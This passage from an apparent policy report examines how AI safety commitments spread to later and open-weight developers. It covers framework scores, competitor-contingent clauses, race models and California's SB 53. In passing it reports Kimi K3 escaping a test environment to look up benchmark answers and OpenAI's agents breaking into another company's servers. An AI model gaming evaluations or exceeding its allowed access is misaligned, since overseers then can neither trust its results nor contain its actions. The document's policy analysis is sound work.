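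Departures can still make safety norms easier to relax. When Leike and Schulman moved to Anthropic, OpenAI lost two people with the standing to argue against a launch. The remaining staff were probably more comfortable on average with OpenAI's direction, as in Harrison and Carroll's simulation. This would produce a cycle in which relaxing a norm drives out its defenders and their absence allows it to relax further. OpenAI's history fits that pattern, but it also fits the simpler explanation that competition and rapid growth pushed the company towards faster launches, and would have done so even if everyone had stayed.

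Anthropic weakened its pause pledge when none of its founders had left, which supports the simpler explanation. A cleaner test would be a founder giving up control for reasons unrelated to the company's direction, such as illness, while the engineers, products and competitors stayed the same. None of these companies has had such a departure.

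## Which later and open-weight AI developers adopted safety commitments

Most companies approaching the frontier have no founders from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they have had to pick up safety norms in other ways, such as reading the leaders' published policies, signing public promises or joining an industry body. Whether they have adopted those norms matters more as their models improve, and by late 2026 some were only a few months behind the leaders.

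### How far behind the followers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had scored as high 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The leading developers also have unreleased models, so the true gap may be larger.

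The result depends on the measure. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another Artificial Analysis index in October. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against judging models from different years on one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its own period.

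The lag has been longer in hacking, one of the dangers that most frontier safety frameworks cover. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the research group Epoch AI's hacking index, is six to seven months behind. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests, including simulated attacks on computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) cites the institute's July estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI then found that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June, on three simulated networks. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so anyone could download that level of hacking ability about five months after Anthropic reached it.

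### The White House promises

Eight more companies joined the seven original signatories of the White House commitments in September 2023, and Apple brought the total to 16 in July 2024. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best, whereas the original had covered only models beyond the industry frontier, so a second-tier developer could no longer argue that its models were too weak to count.

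*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately judged every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 judgements and settled the rest with colleagues. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

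The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, while the other ten signatories averaged 40.7%. The Forum is a non-profit industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Joining the Forum could itself earn a company one or two of the 30 possible points, for sharing information, but that would explain less than 7 percentage points of the 34-point gap.

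Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September, 69.0% to 44.6%. This advantage came entirely from the six Forum members, all of which signed in July. The only other July signatory, Inflection, scored 37%, possibly because it lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024. Microsoft, whose founders gave up control long ago, scored 73%.

Unlike the chemical industry's Responsible Care, the Forum attracted companies with better records than the rest. The study has no scores from before they joined, so it doesn't show that the Forum improved them. The comparison also mixes different kinds of business. Some signatories outside the Forum lost points for not describing how they protect model weights, even though they hardly develop models of their own. Others gained points on watermarking because they made no audio or images to watermark.

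The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and zeros for 11 of the 16. Some of the 11 may have good security that they prefer not to describe. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a low score can mean that a company broke a commitment or that it kept it without saying so publicly.

### What the published frameworks promise

Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at Seoul and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Ten of the 12 companies with a safety framework in December 2025 were original signatories. The signatories without a framework included Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

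A follower could write a much better framework by copying from its competitors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, drawing on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and three smaller developers, Magic, Naver and Cohere, scored between 8% and 11%. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%. The leaders' frameworks are public, so the followers lacked the willingness to make the same promises, or the staff to carry them out.

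G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, came third with 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, so the score may partly reflect advice on what SaferAI looks for. G42 is also an encouraging example of a later entrant adopting stronger promises with outside help.

Three of SaferAI's criteria concern risk culture directly:

- "Tone from the top" covers whether leaders commit themselves to managing risk. Anthropic, G42, xAI and Amazon each scored 50%.
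- "Risk culture" covers whether staff deal with risk in their daily work. NVIDIA scored 75%, partly for promising regular safety drills, but eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less.
- "Speak-up culture" covers whether staff can raise concerns safely. Anthropic and G42 each scored 90%. Anthropic's framework promised anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation.

SaferAI gave xAI 50% on risk culture despite the company's poor safety record, partly because xAI said it might survey employees about future developments in AI. SaferAI based its scores on documents and acknowledged that companies may not do what they have written. The scores therefore measure what Schein calls espoused values, which are the easiest part of a safety culture for a later entrant to copy.

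### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do as well as what they promise. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, from public documents, news reports, test results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, though not all of them graded every area. The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 2.0 for a C and 0 for an F, and averaged them. The table compares the results with those of the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

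| Company | Overall score, winter 2025 | Overall score, summer 2026 | Grade for safety framework, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 | F |

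The top three companies' average fell slightly, from 2.35 to 2.32. The average for the other five companies in both editions fell from 1.08 to 0.84, even though Meta improved after publishing a more detailed framework. The gap between the two groups therefore widened, when it should have narrowed if safety norms were spreading steadily to later entrants.

Changes to the index could have produced some of this. In 2026 the institute added two indicators under "current harms", one on serious incidents and one on military use. But Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades in that area improved. The followers' grades fell most in risk assessment and governance, where the indicators stayed the same. In both areas, grades fell for Z.ai, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek and rose for Meta.

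The grading panel also changed, with two of the eight experts from 2025 leaving and one new expert joining. So few people grade each area that adding a strict grader or losing a lenient one could noticeably shift an average. Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades for risk assessment also fell, from B to C+, so the panel might have become stricter. The gap between the leaders and the rest is too large to be explained by the change in graders, but the evidence that it is widening is weaker.

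### Moonshot's deliberate cut

Moonshot signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments, and it was not among the 12 companies with a framework in December 2025. It still gave up some of its best model's ability for safety. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, as Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported. Moonshot then tested how often several models could exploit real software flaws:

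| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, released in July | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts reduced the new model's gain over its predecessor by about a sixth, from 57.2 points to 47.7. They also left Moonshot's model behind a rival open-weight model on a skill that legitimate security researchers want. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) called the company's frankness about these losses unusual for a model launch.

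The protection is limited, because a malicious user can download DeepSeek's model instead. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending what freely available models could do. By that standard, Moonshot could leave more hacking material in its next model if a competitor releases a more dangerous model first.

Moonshot was also under pressure. In July, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The White House accused Moonshot that month of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers. The cuts may therefore reflect outside attention as much as the company's own culture. Even so, Moonshot withheld the stronger model when it could have published it, which is better evidence of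 a safety norm than most of the frameworks provide.

### DeepSeek, Mistral and the Chinese commitments

DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments and has not published a safety framework. But in December 2024 it was one of 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, that signed safety commitments from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. These were similar to the Seoul commitments and included testing models for serious dangers, setting up safety teams and being open about what models can do.

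This suggests that the norm of making such promises reached China within months, but it is much weaker evidence that the promised practices did. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave companies without frameworks some credit for signing safety commitments, though one reviewer called these commitments "generic and used only as a reference". In 2025, the institute had noted that DeepSeek's employees were becoming more outspoken about the dangers of advanced AI and that the company was helping to set standards for managing those dangers, but DeepSeek still got an F for risk assessment the following summer.

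Mistral, a French company that also releases open-weight models, did sign the Seoul commitments but had no safety framework two years later. The agreement set no penalty for this. Mistral knew the norm and had promised to follow it, unlike a company that has never heard of DNA screening. The reviewers found that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them.

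Z.ai made the same promise as Mistral and missed the same deadline, but has since done more than Mistral. It answered both editions of the institute's survey. In 2025, the institute reported that Z.ai let outside evaluators publish their results without censorship, something none of the 12 companies had promised in their frameworks. Z.ai also helped develop Tse and colleagues' risk framework for open-weight models. A company can therefore adopt some safety practices before it writes a safety policy.

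### Amazon's Ergo and the Paris Call

Amazon has made nearly every safety commitment available to a later entrant. It signed the White House and Seoul commitments, joined the Frontier Model Forum and published a safety framework. SaferAI scored its plans for securing model weights at 74%, the highest of any company.

On 1 December 2026, Amazon publicly released Ergo's weights. The strongest promises in Amazon's framework are meant to prevent the theft of model weights, so they no longer protect Ergo, whose weights anyone can download. The promises that matter for Ergo are the ones that apply before release. Amazon promised to test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and to apply "appropriate safeguards" if it found them. That wording lets Amazon decide which safeguards are enough for a model it can't recall.

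On Raschka's measure, Ergo is about as capable as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June with safeguards. Within days, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, citing national security. Similar scores on a general index don't show that Ergo is equally good at hacking. Kimi K3 was only about three months behind on the same index when Moonshot released it, but it was far behind American models at writing exploits. Still, the comparison shows how soon after Fable 5's release an American company with a full set of commitments was willing to publish the weights of a model at roughly that level.

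Some companies that signed earlier safety commitments have not signed later ones. On 9 November 2026, ten companies and six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already made stronger promises elsewhere, so signing committed them to little that was new. Google has a framework and one of the three best scores on the index, so its absence is weak evidence of carelessness, and ranking these companies by signatures would put them in the wrong order.

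### Why the followers score lower

Company size explains little of the gap. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA are among the largest companies in the world, yet SaferAI scored their frameworks at 19% on average, well below Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Apple ranked last on the White House commitments. Very small developers such as Magic may find it hard to pay for a safety team, but Alibaba can afford one.

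Disclosure habits explain more, at least for Z.ai and Alibaba. If a company tests its models carefully but publishes nothing, reviewers have little to grade on risk assessment. Outsiders can still run safety benchmarks on its models without its cooperation. These benchmarks count towards the current-harms grade, where Z.ai and Alibaba each got C−, 0.3 points below the C that OpenAI and Google DeepMind received on the 4-point scale. On risk assessment, which depends much more on what companies publish, Z.ai and Alibaba got F and the other two got C+, a gap of 2.3 points.

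This doesn't prove that Z.ai and Alibaba have good undisclosed procedures, because a model can behave well on benchmarks even if nobody has checked whether it could help build a weapon. Answering the institute's questions didn't help much, since Z.ai replied and scored 0.88, while Alibaba didn't reply and scored 0.87. A lack of disclosure doesn't explain the results for DeepSeek and Mistral, which also did badly on the benchmarks.

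Chinese companies may write fewer voluntary policies because they expect the state to set the rules. The 2025 edition of the index praised several practices that Chinese law requires, including labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. In 2026, the reviewers attributed much of the Chinese companies' scores to regulation and criticized the companies' "complete passivity" about the greatest dangers. A company without a safety culture may still be safe enough if it obeys a strict law that covers the relevant danger. But Kimi K3 helped the British and American testers with cyberattacks, which suggests that China's rules had left at least one gap.

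The criteria may also favour Western companies. Companies get credit for signing a European code of practice, reporting to a G7 process and publishing a whistleblowing policy, none of which is an obvious priority for a Chinese company. The institute tried to correct for this by giving reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation, and one of the seven reviewers works in Beijing. Such a bias could have lowered the Chinese companies' scores, but it can't explain why xAI and Mistral scored below Z.ai and Alibaba.

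All four companies on the index without a safety framework release open-weight models. Releasing weights rules out some safety promises, such as monitoring users, but a developer can still promise to test a model first and withhold the weights if the results are bad. Meta and NVIDIA both release open-weight models and have frameworks, so releasing weights doesn't prevent a company from writing one.

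For a long time, later developers could also say that their models were too weak to need elaborate safeguards. In July 2026 this was still a reasonable argument about hacking. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 solved 32% of ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, while leading American models averaged 76%. The Future of Life Institute had finished collecting its evidence in June, so its low grades describe companies that could still make this argument.

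By November, anyone could download a model that matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, so the best open-weight developers could no longer argue that their models were too far behind the frontier to need a safety policy. Trailing the frontier was never a good reason to put off writing one. When Anthropic wrote its framework, its best model was Claude 2, which was far weaker than anything Mistral or DeepSeek releases today. Cohere and Naver have published frameworks without ever leading the field.

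## How less careful competitors change leaders' commitments and total risk

When a capability spreads to less careful developers, the companies that reached it first may lower their own standards. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic cited its competitors' behaviour as the reason for withdrawing its promise to pause development unilaterally if necessary. Several frontier safety frameworks now contain a competitor-contingent clause, which lets a company relax a safeguard if rivals proceed without it. Companies defend these clauses by arguing that one developer's restraint achieves little while others carry on, an argument that is much stronger for some dangers than for others.

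### What the clauses allow

Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of causing a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The only exception, in a footnote, allowed weaker safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent measures. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the 2026 rewrite the policy's most significant update yet.

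The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic now promises to delay development or release in only two situations. Both involve either a model that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or AI research tools that have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

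- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

These promises to delay apply only when rivals are far behind or careful, which has much the same effect as an escape clause that suspends them when rivals are careless. If Anthropic is level with a careless competitor, it has promised no delay. That may well be its situation, because frontier developers have rarely been more than a few months apart. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it may still pause whenever it thinks fit, but any company can do that without a policy.

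OpenAI's clause has the more usual form. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower its safeguards against one kind of danger, such as hacking, if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's. The last condition is weaker than it sounds because almost any safeguard is more protective than none.

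Google DeepMind's clause is vaguer, because it doesn't specify how many other companies must act or how similar their safeguards must be. The framework recommends some safeguards for the whole industry and says that the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others do something similar. The clause may matter little for now, because Google DeepMind (2025) says its standard process includes applying safeguards before a model reaches a danger threshold.

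In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing any model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe if Meta could not reduce the risk. A model would no longer meet that threshold once a rival released one that enabled the same catastrophe. Meta has since published a fuller framework. The Future of Life Institute lists Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the four companies that have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

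| Policy | What loosens the promise | Who decides | What still binds the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A competitor at the same level that has not contained the risk | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, sometimes with the board and the trust | Existing protections against biological and chemical weapons, and regular risk reports |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A competitor's dangerous model without comparable safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate, though the board can reverse the decision | No meaningful rise in overall risk, public notice, and stronger safeguards than the competitor's |
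| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers failing to adopt similar measures | Unclear whether anyone but the executives can halt a launch | No minimum attached to the clause |
| Meta, February 2025 | The same dangerous ability already available elsewhere | A leadership team | A halt if the model uniquely enables a catastrophe and Meta can't reduce the risk |

In every case, the company that would gain from relaxing a safeguard also judges whether it may do so. Anthropic has the strongest check. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. The company has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the risk it adds looks small next to that from competitors' models. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations,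 but executives appoint its members and can decide without it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and rates voluntary commitments the weakest in design.

### The case for the clauses and against them

Anthropic describes its situation as a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models and to influence policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. The clauses also state a company's conditions openly in advance. That may be better than making an unconditional promise it would abandon under pressure, which misleads everyone who relies on it.

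However, Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It gave up a demanding promise because it expected to face that situation, before anyone could see whether it would keep the promise. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers accused the leading companies of changing the standards they had set themselves and thereby undermining safety frameworks generally. They recommended that Anthropic restore its pause commitment. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause also drew criticism when the company published it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the same document, concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment", because it leaves open how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

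One developer's use of its clause can also trigger another's. Suppose a careless newcomer releases a dangerous model, and OpenAI lowers its safeguards to slightly above the newcomer's level. Google DeepMind could then point to two developers with weak protection, one of them a leader, and lower its own. Each step might comply with the relevant policy, yet the industry would end up just above the standard of its least careful member. The outcome depends heavily on how careful the next entrant is. If every developer is careful, none has an excuse to lower its safeguards, so the same interdependence could also hold standards up.

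Recent calls for a pause also depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development in 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But none of the companies offered to stop first, and the Future of Life Institute notes that every proposal requires developers in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on verifiable terms.

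OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is better evidence of what these policies can still achieve. The company announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its next model, Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Its framework required it to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, and put its largest training run on hold. It also introduced monitoring that uses roughly 20% more computing power (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September and set out stronger safeguards for the model's release.

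These were real sacrifices, and OpenAI made them without waiting for its competitors to do the same. But they came weeks after its agents had broken into another company's servers, an incident that OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites alongside Astra's abilities. OpenAI was also changing the rule while applying it. In 2025, the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached the critical level, but it announced the rewrite only after concluding that Astra, which was awaiting release, might already have reached it.

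### Adding up the risk

To see how much one developer's care is worth, suppose that developer i has a probability pᵢ of causing a catastrophe over some period, and that the developers' chances are independent. The world avoids catastrophe only if every developer does, so the total risk is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With three developers at 1% risk each, the total risk is 3.0%. Adding a fourth developer with a 10% risk raises the total to 12.7%. If the original three then eliminated their own risk, the total would still be 10%, whereas reducing the newcomer's risk to 1% would cut it to 3.9%.

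Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the pattern holds whenever one developer is much more dangerous than the rest. A careful leader might reduce the danger more by helping the newcomer, or by lobbying for a law that covers it, than by perfecting its own safeguards. American nuclear utilities were in a similar position after Three Mile Island. They responded by inspecting one another, whereas a competitor-contingent clause allows a developer to take less care when a rival is careless.

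### Whether restraint is useless when rivals proceed

The weak form of the companies' argument is that a catastrophe will happen anyway if rivals are careless, so one more careless developer makes no difference. A developer's own contribution to the total is the chance that it causes a catastrophe and every rival avoids one:

pᵢ × (the product of 1 − pⱼ for every rival j)

If a company and its four rivals each have an independent 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 41%. By stopping, the company would reduce the total by 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 6.6 percentage points. If each rival's risk were 50%, stopping would reduce it by only 0.6 points. So for accidents, a company can't justify continuing by pointing to its rivals unless they are almost certain to cause a catastrophe themselves. A company that believed this would have a strong reason to demand that governments stop everyone, but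 a weak reason to take part itself.

Anthropic argues more convincingly that a pause would make its rivals more dangerous. Suppose a careful company with a 1% risk competes with four rivals at 10% each. If it withdrew, total risk would fall by 0.66 percentage points. But that benefit would disappear if its absence raised each rival's risk to only 10.23%, perhaps because nobody else would publish safety research or set an example. If the company's own risk were 10%, its rivals' risk would have to rise to 12.3% to cancel the benefit of withdrawing. The case for carrying on is therefore strongest for the most careful company, which gives every company an incentive to believe it is the most careful.

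A careful company's progress could also make its rivals hurry. If that raised each rival's risk by the same 0.23 points, the harm from carrying on would roughly double. Anthropic's safety framework probably encouraged OpenAI to write one, but Anthropic had held back its first chatbot partly for fear of making rivals hurry. The argument depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured that.

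The developers' risks may not be independent, as assumed above, because they use similar training methods and a hidden flaw in one company's models may be present in the others'. In the extreme case, five developers that each have a 10% risk would all fail together or not at all. The total risk would then be 10% instead of 41%, and one company's withdrawal would not reduce it. The real situation is probably somewhere between full independence and this extreme, so one company's restraint would reduce total risk by less than the 6.6 points calculated above. Shared flaws also make shared safety research more valuable, because one fix could protect everyone.

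### When an attacker can choose the model

When misuse is deliberate, the weakest protection matters more than the sum of everyone's risks, because an attacker can choose the least protected model. Suppose five models are equally good at hacking, but four block 99% of malicious requests and the fifth blocks none. An attacker who knows about the fifth can use it, so improving the others to 99.9% would not hinder that attacker. OpenAI's framework justifies its clause in a similar way, on the grounds that another developer's unprotected model would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce the risk.

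This argument applies only to what the unprotected model can already do. If a company's model is better at hacking than anything available without safeguards, weakening its protection gives attackers new capabilities. Some attackers are also lazy or badly informed and use whatever they already have, just as a malicious buyer of DNA might not know which suppliers skip screening. Running the largest open-weight models requires expensive hardware, whereas anyone with an account can use a chatbot. Safeguards on a widely used model therefore remain useful, though less so, after a rival releases an unprotected one.

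Open weights make the change permanent because nobody can recall them once they are published. If a company fixes or withdraws a poorly protected closed model, competitors lose their justification for having relaxed their own safeguards. With open weights, the level of danger that companies use for comparison can only rise, so a clause that permits weaker safeguards may remain in effect indefinitely after one careless release.

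A well-written clause would therefore treat misuse and accidents differently. OpenAI's clause applies the same rule to biological and chemical weapons and hacking, where much of the danger comes from malicious users, and to AI self-improvement, where, according to the framework, people could lose control of the AI system. A rival's recklessness is no reason for OpenAI to take more risk of losing control. OpenAI's condition about overall risk ought to stop it from doing so, since adding several percentage points to that risk plainly makes a meaningful difference. But the condition only works if OpenAI's executives estimate the added risk honestly while a launch is waiting.

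### The race to the precipice

The calculations above mostly treat each developer's risk as fixed. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built a model in which developers choose it, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). It works like this:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. A larger μ means that skill matters more relative to risk-taking.
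- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
- The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.
- A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe victory at 1 − e. The number e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

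The winner's safety depends on what the teams know about one another. The table gives the results when μ and e are both 1, with the safety level capped at 1.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Risk with 2 teams | Risk with 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own capability | μ / (ne) | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | c / (ne − e + 1) | 67% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | lead over the runner-up / e | 67% | 83% |

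More teams usually make the race more dangerous here, because each has to give up more safety for a reasonable chance of winning. But if teams care little about who wins and know only their own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk, since the best of many teams is likely to be more capable and can give up less safety.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also concluded that information makes the race more dangerous. The risk rises mainly when teams learn their own strength, because a team that knows it is weak can win only by taking large risks. Learning about rivals has a less consistent effect. With two teams and e lowered to 0.5, the same formulas give a risk of zero when teams know nothing, 56% when each knows only its own capability and 42% when each also knows its rival's. So the model doesn't give rivals a general reason to hide their progress from one another, although people sometimes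 cite it as if it did.

The bottom row of the table closely resembles Anthropic's promise to delay for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. At full enmity, the leader uses exactly its lead for safety, because a runner-up that knows the size of the gap would overtake it if it did more. At e = 0.5, the leader can devote twice its lead to safety, because the runner-up would rather let a careful rival win than win recklessly. Reducing hostility between developers could therefore increase safety as much as lengthening the lead.

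Critics have mostly questioned the race model's assumptions. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, points out that customers, courts and regulators normally give companies reasons to make safe products, and argues that developers can cooperate if they trust each other and share the gains. The race model leaves all of this out and has a single winner, whereas real companies release a series of AI models and can lose business after an accident. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, models a race with many rounds and finds that the case for cutting corners depends on how soon somebody can win. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh worried in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race could itself encourage developers to neglect safety.

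The assumption that safety always reduces speed reasonably describes OpenAI's August pause and its new monitoring. It fits less well elsewhere, since the nuclear plants that changed owners produced more electricity without any visible loss of safety. The model is best read as an account of what happens if the prize for coming first is enormous and nobody outside the race punishes recklessness, and its percentages are not forecasts.

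### What a lead of a few months buys

A careful developer's lead helps against misuse because it gives other people time to prepare before a careless developer catches up. The clearest example is software security, where a software maker can use a model to find unknown flaws first, then write and distribute fixes. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos identified thousands of such flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and that some runs cost under $50. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage.

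The most recent open-weight model to match a leading closed model in government hacking tests did so about five months later. Suppose, for illustration, that once a fix exists, half of the remaining vulnerable computers install it every two months. If fixes are ready on the first day, 18% of the computers are still vulnerable after five months. If defenders take three months to get access to the model and write the fixes, only two months are left to install them, and 50% are still vulnerable. An early start can therefore matter as much as a longer lead. In practice, defenders will also miss some flaws, and attackers can use each published fix to find the flaw on computers that haven't installed it.

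A developer can waste its lead by selling a new capability to everyone at once with weak safeguards, because attackers then get it at the same time as defenders. Speeding up may not help either. If followers learn from the leader's work and still catch up five months later, everyone gets the capability sooner, but defenders still have only five months to prepare.

A lead reduces the risk of accidents only if the leader slows down, perhaps to test a model for longer or to study why it misbehaves, and slowing down uses up the lead. A developer five months ahead could spend about five months on safety before its rivals caught up, or somewhat less if they were also learning from its published work. Anthropic's promise to delay would lapse at around that point, whether or not the company had solved the safety problem.

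Biological defences take longer to put in place than software fixes. The new American rules on screening DNA orders, for example, take full effect eleven months after their publication. If a closed model gained a dangerous ability in biology on the day the rules were published, and an open-weight model matched it five months later, the rules would not take full effect for another six months.

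## Which later AI developers the new laws reach

A law can bind a company whose leaders have never signed a safety commitment and see no need for one. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have turned parts of the voluntary safety frameworks into legal duties, though each law covers only some developers. California, New York and the EU choose which developers to cover mainly by how much computation went into a model. That measure works worst for companies that build capable models with little computation, as later entrants often can because they can copy methods the first developers found by trial and error.

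### What SB 53 requires

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, so whether a model qualifies depends on the computation used to train it rather than on what it can do.

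A developer's duties depend on its size:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.
- A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. It sends the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, as the tracking site PolicyRisk notes, so a small subsidiary of a big company can't escape by pointing to its own accounts.

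The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. But the penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that skips its reports faces no fine under that clause.

For a company that already had a framework, the main change is that breaking it is now unlawful. The company can still rewrite the framework, and it can relax a safeguard without breaking the framework if a clause allows this in response to competitors' actions. A company like Alibaba, which easily exceeds the revenue threshold and had no framework in the summer of 2026, would have more to do. It would have to write a framework if it trained a model above the computation threshold and released it in California.

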